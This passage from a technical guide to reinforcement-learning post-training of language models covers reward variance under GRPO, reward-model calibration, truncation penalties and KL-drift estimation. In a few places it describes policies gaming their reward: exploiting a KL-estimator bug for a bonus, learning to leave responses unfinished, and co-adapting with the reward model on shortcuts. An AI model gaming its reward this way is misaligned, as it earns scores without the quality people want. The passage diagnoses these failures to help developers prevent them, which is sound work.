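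When all the rewards in a group are equal, the right fix depends on the cause. If the prompts are too hard, the rewards are all zeros and the curve stays near the bottom. This is reward collapse, because a more capable policy could score higher. If the prompts are too easy, the rewards are all ones from the first step and the curve starts near its ceiling, so the policy can learn little from the training set. A policy that learns to solve its prompts during the run also ends up with groups of all ones, but its curve rises first, and training has worked. These last two cases look the same in the log of a single late batch, but the initial policy's success rate on the same prompts distinguishes them.

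A run that starts with no reward is called a cold start. If the success rate is 0.0001, a batch of 512 responses has a 5% chance of containing any correct answer, so most updates have no signal from any prompt. But the reward can be zero even when the task is not too hard. If the code that extracts the answer misses a correct one, the policy gets a zero for solving the problem, and easier prompts will not help. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about failed and repaired runs on one or a few GPUs, recommends checking the variance within groups, the extraction code and the reward for correct formatting.

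Learned reward models rarely give two different responses exactly the same score, so RLHF runs seldom produce groups with identical scores, but they do produce groups with nearly equal ones. Scores can also become nearly equal because the policy has lost entropy and writes almost the same response every time.

### Whether rescaling restores the signal

Adam, the usual optimiser, only partly corrects for small gradients. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so multiplying every gradient by 0.01 changes almost nothing. But it does this after adding up the gradients from all prompts in the batch, so each prompt's share of the total stays the same. If one prompt contributes a gradient of 0.25 to a weight and another contributes 0.0099, the second supplies about 4% of the total both before and after Adam rescales it. If all prompts have tiny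 gradients, Adam can enlarge the total, but it enlarges the sampling noise too.

The experiments support this reasoning. Razin and colleagues used Adam in the GRUE runs and the classification tasks, and reward still failed to improve on prompts where it varied little. The failure was more severe with plain gradient descent in the classification tasks, so Adam helps somewhat but doesn't remove the cause.

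A more serious objection is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales each prompt separately. Scores of 1.999, 2, 2 and 2.001 give the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3. The division would also cancel the factor of 0.001 that slowed training with the perfectly accurate reward model in the RLOO experiments, so that result should not apply to GRPO in the same form.

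Dividing by the standard deviation helps only a little when successes are rare. In the two-response example, a group in which a fraction $q$ of the answers is correct produces a gradient on $z$ of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Averaged over groups of eight, the gradient is 0.026 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.46 at $p = 0.5$. The first is 18 times smaller than the second, compared with 25 times smaller without the division. The gap remains large because most groups at $p = 0.01$ contain no correct answer, so their rewards don't differ from the group mean and they produce no gradient with or without the division.

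Reward variance still affects how fast the curve rises under GRPO. Under the idealised update described earlier, the mean reward rises by the step size $\eta$ times the variance. With GRPO's normalised advantage, it rises by $\eta$ times the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues used GRPO to repeat their comparison of public reward models on the three smaller policies, and for each policy the reward model with the highest variance again produced the largest increase in the training reward.

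When the scores differ only slightly, dividing by their standard deviation scales the advantages back up, whatever caused the difference. Suppose four explanations of the tides are equally good, but small errors in the reward model give them scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02. GRPO assigns advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, the same as if the scores were 1, 2, 2 and 3. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents this only if it is large compared with the errors. Errors that are unrelated to one another make the updates noisier, while errors that consistently favour some feature, such as a confident opening sentence, teach the policy that feature from prompts on which its responses do not differ in quality.

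No experiment described here directly measures this amplification under GRPO. The closest evidence comes from preliminary runs in which Razin and colleagues multiplied all rewards by a constant. This did not change the trends they had found, and they warn that scaling up the rewards also scales up the noise in the gradient estimate.

### Remedies

The best-supported remedy for prompts that are too hard is a short phase of supervised training before PPO. On NarrativeQA, supervised training followed by PPO reached a training reward of 0.537, compared with 0.101 for PPO alone. When Razin and colleagues used only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual supervised steps, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. The shortened phase produced a clearly worse model than the full one, but PPO then closed most of the gap. This would be expected if the warm-up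 mainly gives the policy some good responses to reinforce. Raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.05, for example, makes the gradient $p(1-p)$ almost 50 times larger.

They also tried to create more variation without labelled answers, but nothing they tried on NarrativeQA beat the default training reward of 0.101. Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher gave rewards between 0.012 and 0.053, higher sampling temperatures between 0.044 and 0.077, and an entropy bonus between 0.011 and 0.080. The pattern was the same on ToTTo and CommonGen. A language model has so many possible outputs that making it more random mostly produces more kinds of bad response.

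Standard RLHF already includes supervised fine-tuning, so a flat curve is more likely when the reinforcement-learning prompts differ from the supervised ones. In that case, a few example answers to the kinds of prompts that the supervised data lacked may be enough to get the reward rising. This warm-up requires someone to write or find good answers, which is impossible for problems that nobody can solve yet.

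Partial credit changes the reward instead of the policy. If eight programs fail a suite of ten tests, an all-or-nothing checker gives each program zero. Awarding a tenth of a point per passed test separates a program that passes seven from one that passes two. Verma recommends trying supervised training first, then partial credit if the reward is still stuck at zero. This order is based on practical experience, not a controlled comparison. Partial credit works only if the steps it rewards lead towards a full solution. Otherwise the policy may learn to earn only the easy points, as the small models in *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* seem to have done.

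Prompt selection concentrates training on prompts that the policy sometimes solves, without changing the policy or the reward. The gradient $p(1-p)$ is largest at a success rate of 0.5 and falls to about a third of that at 0.1 or 0.9. Estimating these rates takes many samples. A policy that solves a prompt 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of ten attempts, so a filter based on ten attempts would discard many hard prompts from which the policy could still learn. The selection also goes out of date as the policy improves, so developers need to retest rejected prompts periodically.

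Larger groups are less likely to be unanimous. At a success rate of 0.01, going from eight responses to 64 lowers the share of unanimous groups from 92% to 53%, but each prompt takes eight times as much compute. If the total number of responses is fixed, larger groups do not produce more correct answers, because 64 responses at this success rate contain 0.64 correct ones on average, whether they answer one prompt or eight.

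*DAPO*'s dynamic sampling replaces unanimous groups with new ones, so the number of contributing groups doesn't shrink as the policy learns to solve its prompts. The method suits a training set that is mostly solved, but it requires many extra responses when most prompts are too hard. At a success rate of 0.01 and eight responses per group, the code has to generate about 13 groups, or just over 100 responses, for each group it keeps. If the policy never solves a prompt, resampling can't produce a useful group for it, and the filter removes that prompt from training.

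## Reward models with the wrong scale, offset or range

Policy-gradient training depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. A reward model can rank responses well and still spoil a run because its scores are too close together for the chosen $\beta$, or because they fall below the fixed score given as a penalty. Its scores can also become unreliable when the policy writes responses unlike those in the comparison data.

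### What a gap between scores should mean

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of $D$ between two scores means that a person prefers the higher-scoring response with probability $1/(1+e^{-D})$. A reward model is calibrated if people's choices match this prediction. Suppose it gives many pairs of responses a gap of 2. The formula predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 70% of the time, the gap is too large, and solving the formula for $D$ gives the calibrated value:

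$$D = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.85$$

Multiplying every score by 0.42 would correct the predictions for these pairs. Ranking accuracy would stay the same because the order of the responses wouldn't change, but the reward variance would fall to about 18% of its previous value. Calibration, accuracy and variance are therefore separate properties. A reward model that gave every response the same score would predict 50% for every pair. This prediction is perfectly calibrated if the pairs are in random order, but the model could not rank any responses and its reward variance would be zero.

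The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across groups of similar predictions, weighted by group size. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, computed it for reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four candidate responses for most prompts. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and keeping to the question, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The researchers left the effect of calibration on fine-tuning to future work.

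Miscalibration is easy to reduce on a fixed dataset. Platt scaling replaces the gap $D$ in the formula with $aD + b$ and fits $a$ and $b$ to observed choices. *WildReward* (2026), a paper on learning reward models from real user interactions, reports an ECE below 3% on one benchmark using this method. Whether this correction helps the policy depends on how the training code uses the scores.

### Scale and the drift penalty

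The code weighs the score against the drift penalty, so the scale of the scores matters in relation to $\beta$. For the objective $J(\theta)$ given earlier, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The score appears only as $r/\beta$, so dividing every score by ten has the same effect on this optimum as multiplying $\beta$ by ten.

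Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their scores differ by 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The gap divided by $\beta$ is 4, so the best policy produces the higher-scoring response 98% of the time. If the scores are ten times smaller, the ratio is 0.4, and the best policy produces it only 60% of the time. The reward curve then levels off after a small rise, even if the optimiser works perfectly. A low KL divergence that has stopped growing would fit this explanation. If the scores are ten times too large, the KL penalty hardly restrains the policy.

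If every gap is too large by the same factor, developers can compensate by raising $\beta$, and they may do so unknowingly when they tune $\beta$ by trial and error. A single $\beta$ can't correct gaps that are too large for coding questions and too small for stories. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the relation between scores and probabilities varies by prompt and that a single Platt fit can't capture the variation.

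GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels a tenfold change in the scores but makes the strength of the separate drift penalty vary between prompts. For a group with standard deviation $s$, the update points in the same direction as one that uses raw scores and a penalty coefficient of $\beta s$. Relative to the raw scores, the penalty is therefore a tenth as strong when $s = 0.1$ as when $s = 1$.

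### Normalisation, clipping and whitening

Developers often transform rewards or advantages to keep their size stable. Whitening is the batch normalisation described earlier, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The common transformations have different effects:

| Operation | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Dividing scores by their standard deviation | The scale, and therefore the balance between score and drift penalty |
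| Subtracting the mean score as well | The scale and the offset |
| Clipping scores to a fixed range | The gaps between responses beyond the same limit, which become zero |
| Whitening PPO's advantages | The size and mean of the advantages, but not the balance between score and penalty |

PPO code usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before it whitens the advantages, so whitening rescales both by the same factor. The balance between them doesn't change, which means whitening can't correct a badly chosen $\beta$.

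Zheng and colleagues compared several of these operations on a seven-billion-parameter Chinese model. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation had little effect on training. Normalising and clipping the rewards made training more stable. However, with a clipping limit of 0.3 standard deviations, the KL divergence and other warning signs still rose steadily, and the researchers expect such a run to fail if it continues. Looser limits produced higher rewards late in training, but people did not necessarily rate those policies better. The researchers recommend combining loose clipping with other restraints on the policy.

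If the scores follow a normal distribution, a limit of 0.3 sets 76% of them to either -0.3 or 0.3. A response one standard deviation above the mean then gets the same reward as a response three standard deviations above it, so training doesn't push the policy toward the better one.

Whitening can also change the incentive to write long responses. Huang and colleagues found that their summarisation policies wrote shorter summaries with reward whitening and that the judge preferred these summaries less often. Among summaries of similar length, the policies performed about equally well with and without it. Their whitening code adds the mean back, which turns a reward $v$ into

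$$\frac{v-m}{s} + m = \frac{v}{s} + m\Big(1-\frac{1}{s}\Big)$$

where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. The second term is the same for every reward in the batch. PPO's rewards belong to individual tokens, so a longer response collects this term more often. Suppose all responses have 50 tokens, with a score of 2 on the last token and no drift penalty. Then $m$ is 0.04 and $s$ is 0.28, so whitening multiplies the score to 7.1 and adds −0.10 to every token. Ten extra tokens would cost as much as 0.29 points of the original score. This incentive could explain the shorter summaries, although Huang and colleagues did not test it.

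### Offsets and the penalty for a missing EOS token

Adding a constant to every score normally makes no difference, because the baseline changes by the same amount. GRPO removes the constant exactly by subtracting the group mean. PPO's critic has to learn the constant first, which may take some updates.

An offset in the reward is misleading when someone reads a single score as a probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, applied the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to the raw scores of a public reward model. This predicted that 90% of responses were correct, but only 47% were. The error arose because the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the zero point of the scores. The same offset would be harmless in a method that compares responses to one prompt, because it cancels.

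An offset can damage training when the code gives some responses a reward that doesn't come from the reward model. Huang and colleagues describe one such rule, which they suspect OpenAI used in its early summarisation work. If a response has no EOS token, usually because it reached the length limit, the code replaces its score with −1. The rule supplies a reward where the reward model has no valid one, and is also meant to discourage overlong responses.

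A reward of −1 for truncated responses discourages truncation only if finished responses earn more than −1 on average. If they average −3, a truncated response earns two points more than a finished one. In a GRPO group of eight with one truncated response and seven finished ones at −3, the truncated response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. A single correct answer in a group of eight would produce the same advantages, so the update trains the policy not to finish. As the share of truncated responses grows from 5% to 40%, the mean reward rises from −2.9 to −2.2, so the reward curve looks healthy.

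Complete summaries can score that low. Two examples from the one-billion-parameter supervised model of Huang and colleagues ended properly but scored −3.4 and −4.0. The reward model's offset was set so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero, which evidently doesn't keep a weaker model's summaries above −1. Even so, the final policies in this project learned to end their summaries with an EOS token, and PPO's summaries of the same two posts scored 2.9 and 1.3. The danger is probably greatest early in training, before scores have risen, and when the policy already produces enough truncated responses to learn from.

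When finished responses average 2.0, the rule works as intended, but truncation then pulls the curve down. If 5% of responses are truncated, the mean reward is

$$0.95 \times 2.0 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 1.85$$

If the share grows to 40%, the mean is

$$0.60 \times 2.0 + 0.40 \times (-1) = 0.80$$

The mean has fallen by more than a point although finished responses are as good as before. Plotting the mean score of finished responses alongside the share of truncated ones reveals the cause. A later section covers why responses grow long enough to hit the limit.

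To make the rule safe, developers can set the fixed reward below almost all the scores that finished responses get at the start of training. If they set it far lower than necessary, the policy still learns to finish its responses but learns less about which finished response is better. For example, suppose a GRPO group has three finished responses scoring 1, 2 and 3 and one truncated response. With a fixed reward of −1, the best and worst finished responses differ by 1.35 in advantage. With −10, they differ by only 0.38, because the extreme value increases the group's standard deviation.

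If the code subtracts a fixed amount from the score, as TRL's option does, the penalty doesn't depend on the reward model's offset. But the code then relies on a score for unfinished text, which most reward models weren't trained to evaluate.

### Responses outside the reward model's training range

A reward model computes a number at every token, but its training loss usually applies only to the number at the last token. Huang and colleagues found that the other numbers were almost always negative. For one summary, the values they printed for the tokens before EOS ranged from −7.0 to 0.2, while the valid score at the EOS token was 0.65. Code that reads the score from the wrong position can therefore be wrong by several points. The error varies between responses, so a baseline will not remove it. Before a run, developers can check a few scores by hand, including those of short and truncated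 responses.

Scores read at the right position can still be wrong if the response is unlike those in the reward model's training data. The 2024 study by Huang and colleagues measured this problem in unusual detail, though it is now mainly of historical interest because it used small models and OpenAI's early summarisation data. The training data compared summaries from 47 pairs of models, and the validation data from 241. The one-billion-parameter reward models had an overall accuracy of 0.63 on the validation data, but their accuracy on individual annotation batches ranged from 0.51, hardly better than guessing, to 0.77. The accuracy of the 6.9-billion-parameter models varied less, from 0.63 to 0.77.

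Huang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the score gap. Larger gaps went with higher accuracy, as expected, but the curves did not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They suggest that the variety of the validation data and the uneven accuracy across batches caused this mismatch. A policy in training adds to this variety, because each update changes the kind of response the reward model has to score.

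High accuracy on the original comparisons doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well in PPO. Zheng and colleagues found that their reward models were about as accurate after about 200 steps, or a fifth of an epoch, as after a full epoch, yet PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step model. They concluded that accuracy alone is not a sufficient criterion, but they gave no figures for this comparison and didn't identify the cause. The shorter training may have left the score gaps too small or made the model less reliable on new responses. The critic may also have been weak, since it was initialised from the reward model, although in a separate test they found that the critic's starting point made little difference to the final result.

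### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration adjusts the scale and offset of the scores without retraining the reward model. Platt scaling keeps the order of the responses as long as $a$ is positive, so it can't help where the reward model prefers the worse of two responses. Retraining can change the order. To decide whether to recalibrate or retrain, developers can ask people to compare pairs of responses from the current policy, then check whether the reward model ranks them the same way.

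A small sample is often enough to detect a large error. If people agree with the reward model on 70 of 100 pairs with a reward gap of about 2, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 61% to 79%. This excludes the 88% that the formula predicts, but the calibrated gap could still be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.3. If the agreement rate is near 50%, the model ranks these responses about as well as chance, and rescaling will not help.

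Agnihotri and Kapoor measured how accurate a calibration remains during training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics using GRPO without division by the standard deviation. A larger model from their own company estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing the solution. They fitted the two Platt parameters only once, on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. On the 25,600 answers that the policy produced during training, the ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a standard judge built on the same underlying model and calibrated in the same way.

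Better calibration did not clearly lead to a better policy. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the better-calibrated judge and to 75.5% with the standard one, but the 1.3-point difference is within the noise of a single run. The better-calibrated judge also ranked answers more accurately, so even a clear difference would not have isolated the effect of calibration.

The calibration did not carry over to hard problems. In a run that used only problems the initial policy mostly failed, the judge's average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, while the true rate was 0.17. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the two parameters on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. On fixed datasets from other subjects, a refit of this size reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090 for code and from 0.088 to 0.075 for graduate-level science questions. A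 program can check the answers in these tasks, but in ordinary RLHF people would have to supply the labels, and they often disagree.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why collecting more comparisons of the supervised model's responses may not solve the problem. Training makes a reward model that can't represent human preferences perfectly most accurate on the kinds of response that are common in its data. As the policy changes, other kinds become common, and a reward model with different weights would score them more accurately. Even unlimited data from the supervised model wouldn't remove this error.

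Their method reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the supervised model that wrote the responses and $\pi_{\mathrm{now}}$ is the current policy. If the policy now writes the chosen response four times as often and the rejected one half as often, the pair counts double. The procedure trains the policy for 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model with these weights, makes the current policy the new reference model, and repeats. It needs no new human labels.

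The main experiments used an eight-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges, both to label the comparisons and to evaluate the results. On Reddit summaries, a one-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written references 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three rounds of the new procedure, averaged over three seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano did the labelling and judging, the rates were 57.0% and 70.4%. The gain was smaller on a chatbot task with a Qwen policy, from 66.1% to 69.5%.

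It is less clear that the reweighting itself caused these gains. The exact weights are very noisy, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. In a comparison with one seed, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with an updated reference model but the original reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Updating the reference model alone gave about two thirds of the improvement. Lowering $\beta$ in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method.

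Other methods learn from the policy's new responses instead of reweighting old ones. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the latest responses throughout PPO and reports that this speeds up training. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model on comparisons of the policy's outputs, without further human labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to a reward model that scores written critiques, updating it at every iteration before using its scores. For open-ended tasks graded with a written rubric, *EvoRS* (2026) revises the whole reward system based on grading failures it finds in the policy's current responses.

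Frequent updates can let the policy and the reward model adapt to each other without outside evidence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the two can then come to rely on the same shortcuts. The score would keep rising on responses that people don't prefer, and agreement between the two models would not reveal the problem. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and looking for responses that score unusually high but do poorly in an independent check. Those responses are good candidates for new human labels, as is a random sample, which can catch errors that the check misses.

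## Drift from the reference model

A policy has to move away from the reference model to earn more reward, so a rising KL divergence is not necessarily a problem. KL drift is movement that earns little reward relative to the divergence it adds. For example, a policy has drifted if it swaps common words for rarer ones that score no higher, but the movement is useful if the policy learns to answer the question in its first sentence and its scores rise. The divergence rises in both cases. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without raising reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

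Training logs often contain two KL divergences with similar names. One measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model over the whole run. The other measures how far the policy has moved from the version that sampled the current batch, so it resets to zero with each batch. In TRL's PPO log, these are `objective/kl` and `policy/approxkl_avg`, respectively.

Limiting the KL divergence of each update doesn't necessarily keep the policy close to the reference model. Near the reference model, the divergence from it grows with the square of the distance. A hundred updates of 0.001 nats each add up to about 0.1 nats if their directions are random, but to about 10 nats if they all point the same way. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues saw roughly quadratic growth over training steps, which fits movement in a steady direction, though not necessarily a good one.

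### How much reward a given divergence can bring

The formula given earlier for the best policy under the penalised objective, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$ for one prompt, also gives the price of reward in nats. Solving it for the score gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

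The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Now suppose that the reference model's scores on this prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s$. Multiplying a Gaussian by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts its mean by $s^2/\beta$ and leaves its width unchanged. The divergence between two Gaussians of equal width is the squared shift divided by $2s^2$. Writing $G$ for the gain in mean score,

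$$G = \frac{s^2}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{G^2}{2s^2}, \qquad G = s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

No policy can gain more reward than the optimum at the same divergence, because its penalised reward would then be higher than the optimum's. A gain of one $s$ requires at least 0.5 nats, and a gain of two $s$ requires at least 2. A run that gains one $s$ but reaches 30 nats has sixty times the minimum divergence for that gain, and an ideal policy could have gained 7.7 $s$ at 30 nats. At the optimum, the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ equals half the gain.

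The relevant $s$ is the spread in reward among responses to the same prompt. Using the spread over the whole batch would overstate how much a given divergence can raise mean reward.

### How far to trust the Gaussian estimate

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the limit $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ holds whenever the reference scores have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, where $s$ describes the width of the tails. Somewhat heavier tails add to the limit a term proportional to the divergence. If the scores are truly heavy-tailed, there is no limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high mean reward with almost no divergence.

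Kwa and colleagues also generated 16,000 short texts with Llama 7B-chat and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model. The scores were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. Results for the same reward model on random tokens were ambiguous. The highest score in a normal sample of 16,000 is about four standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to 8 nats. At 30 nats, the formula depends on responses that the reference model would write about once in 200 trillion attempts, and no sample can confirm how they score. The estimate is therefore reasonable for gains of a few $s$, but it is a guess for larger gains.

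The Gaussian formula fails when a checker gives a reward of either 1 or 0. If the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$, a policy that always solves it must have a divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$. At $p = 0.01$, this minimum is 4.6 nats and the reward gain is 0.99, but the formula's maximum gain at that divergence is only 0.30.

Best-of-$n$ sampling gives a benchmark that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. Mroueh proves that, under fairly general assumptions, its divergence from the reference model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.84 nats for 16 responses. If a PPO run raises the score no more than best-of-16 does but diverges by 30 nats, its divergence is at least sixteen times what that gain requires.

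PPO always looks wasteful by this measure. Gao and colleagues found that it used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, which reached only about 10 nats even with 60,000 responses. They advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimise. A ratio of sixty is therefore a reason to read the responses, but an earlier successful run with the same algorithm, prompts and response lengths is a better comparison than best-of-$n$.

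### How drift flattens or lowers the curve

The penalty can grow by more than the score, as in the earlier example, where the penalised reward ended below its starting value. A perfect optimiser would have stopped well before this point, so something other than the exact gradient of the objective must be causing the divergence.

One source of drift is gradient noise. When the rewards for different responses to a prompt barely differ, the sampled gradient is mostly random and moves the policy in directions that the reward doesn't control. Small random changes leave the mean reward flat, but larger ones lower it by damaging abilities that the policy needed to earn its earlier reward.

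Text that is very unlikely under the reference model increases the divergence especially sharply. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly, and the best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this sequence in 1% of its responses would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats but raise mean reward by only about 0.02.

Drift also moves responses outside the range where the reward model is accurate. The reward may then fall, or it may rise while response quality falls.

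The formula for the optimum suggests a way to tell steered movement from noise. At the optimum,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

so among responses to one prompt, those with higher scores should have gained more probability relative to the reference model. If this log-ratio is unrelated to the score across many prompts, the reward isn't what moved the policy. A clear relation shows only that the movement followed the score, which may itself be wrong. This is a consequence of the mathematics, not an established test, and it needs many responses because each log-ratio is noisy.

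### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so training code estimates the divergence from the tokens the policy sampled. The two most common estimators for a token with probability $p$ under the policy and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under the reference model are

$$k_1 = \log\frac{p}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}, \qquad k_3 = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{p} - 1 - \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{p}$$

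Suppose only two tokens are possible:

| Token | $p$ | $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $k_1$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.405 | 0.095 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.144 | 0.144 |

Both averages equal the true divergence. Unlike $k_1$, $k_3$ is never negative for a single token, because $x - 1$ is never smaller than $\log x$. In this example $k_3$ also varies much less from token to token, which is usually why people choose it. But one rare token can cause a spike in a plot of $k_3$. If the policy samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives 0.5, $k_1$ is −6.2 and $k_3$ is 493.

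### When the estimate is negative

The expected value of $k_1$ over the policy's samples is the KL divergence, which is never negative. At the start of training the KL divergence is close to zero, so a batch mean can fall slightly below zero by chance. If the mean stays negative by more than sampling noise, the tokens do not come from the distribution whose probabilities the code is using.

Top-k sampling, which allows only the $k$ most likely tokens, has this effect. Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the reference model gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The true divergence is 0.09. With $k = 2$, the sampler never picks the third token, the only one with a positive $k_1$, so the mean of $k_1$ over the sampled tokens is −0.18.

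The code subtracts $\beta$ times this estimate from the score, so the error gives the policy a bonus. Over 500 tokens at $\beta = 0.05$, the bonus is 4.5 points, which may be more than the policy could gain by writing better. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the task. In the three-token example, the policy can increase the bonus by moving more probability to the token that the sampler never picks.

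A minimum response length can also make the KL estimate negative. The sampler blocks the EOS token until the response is long enough. If EOS has probability 0.1 under the reference model and 0.9 under the policy at a blocked position, the other tokens are on average nine times less likely under the policy, and the sampled token has a $k_1$ of about −2.2. Masking errors can add tokens that the policy never sampled, such as prompt or padding tokens, and a shift by one position pairs tokens with the wrong probabilities. A mismatch between the sampling and training engines is another possible cause, covered in its own section below.

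The problem doesn't show in a log of $k_3$, because its mean in the top-k example is 0.02, which looks like a healthy run with little drift. Logging $k_1$ as well adds almost no overhead. A check before the first update catches a wrong reference checkpoint but not a sampling error, because with the right checkpoint the policy and the reference model are still identical and $k_1$ is zero for every token.

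To avoid these errors, Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution, with top-k off, top-p at 1.0 and no minimum length. If the sampler uses a temperature other than 1.0, the code has to apply the same temperature when it computes the probabilities.

In the forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user training a small Gemma model with a custom reward model saw a KL divergence of −5,530 and an average probability ratio above $10^{15}$, after which the values became undefined. At $\beta = 0.05$, that divergence would add 276 points to the reward. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the failure. The user had also tried setting a minimum length, which can make KL estimates negative. Nobody in the thread identified the cause.

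### The penalty as a reward term or as a loss

An accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the estimate for each sample and the probability of drawing that sample, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi]$$

Adding the KL estimator to the loss and differentiating it, as GRPO code does, gives only the first part of the gradient, while subtracting it from the reward, as PPO code does, gives only the second. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the first part averages to zero for $k_1$. So $k_1$ gives the whole gradient when used as a reward term, but when used as a loss it adds noise without restraining drift.

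The table shows how much the choice matters in the two-token case. It gives the average gradient of the penalty with respect to token A's logit. Positive values lower the token's probability and negative values raise it.

| Estimator and place | $p = 0.5$, $p_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0.25$ | $p = 0.01$, $p_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward (correct) | 0.275 | −0.046 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 |
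| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.250 | −0.490 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | 0.025 | 0.444 |

In the last column, the policy has almost abandoned a token that the reference model uses half the time. With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. Whenever the policy samples the token, $k_3$ is about 45, and this large deduction makes the token even rarer. With $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient points back towards the reference model, but it is the gradient of the reversed divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Combining it with a reward therefore leads to a different optimum from $\pi^*$.

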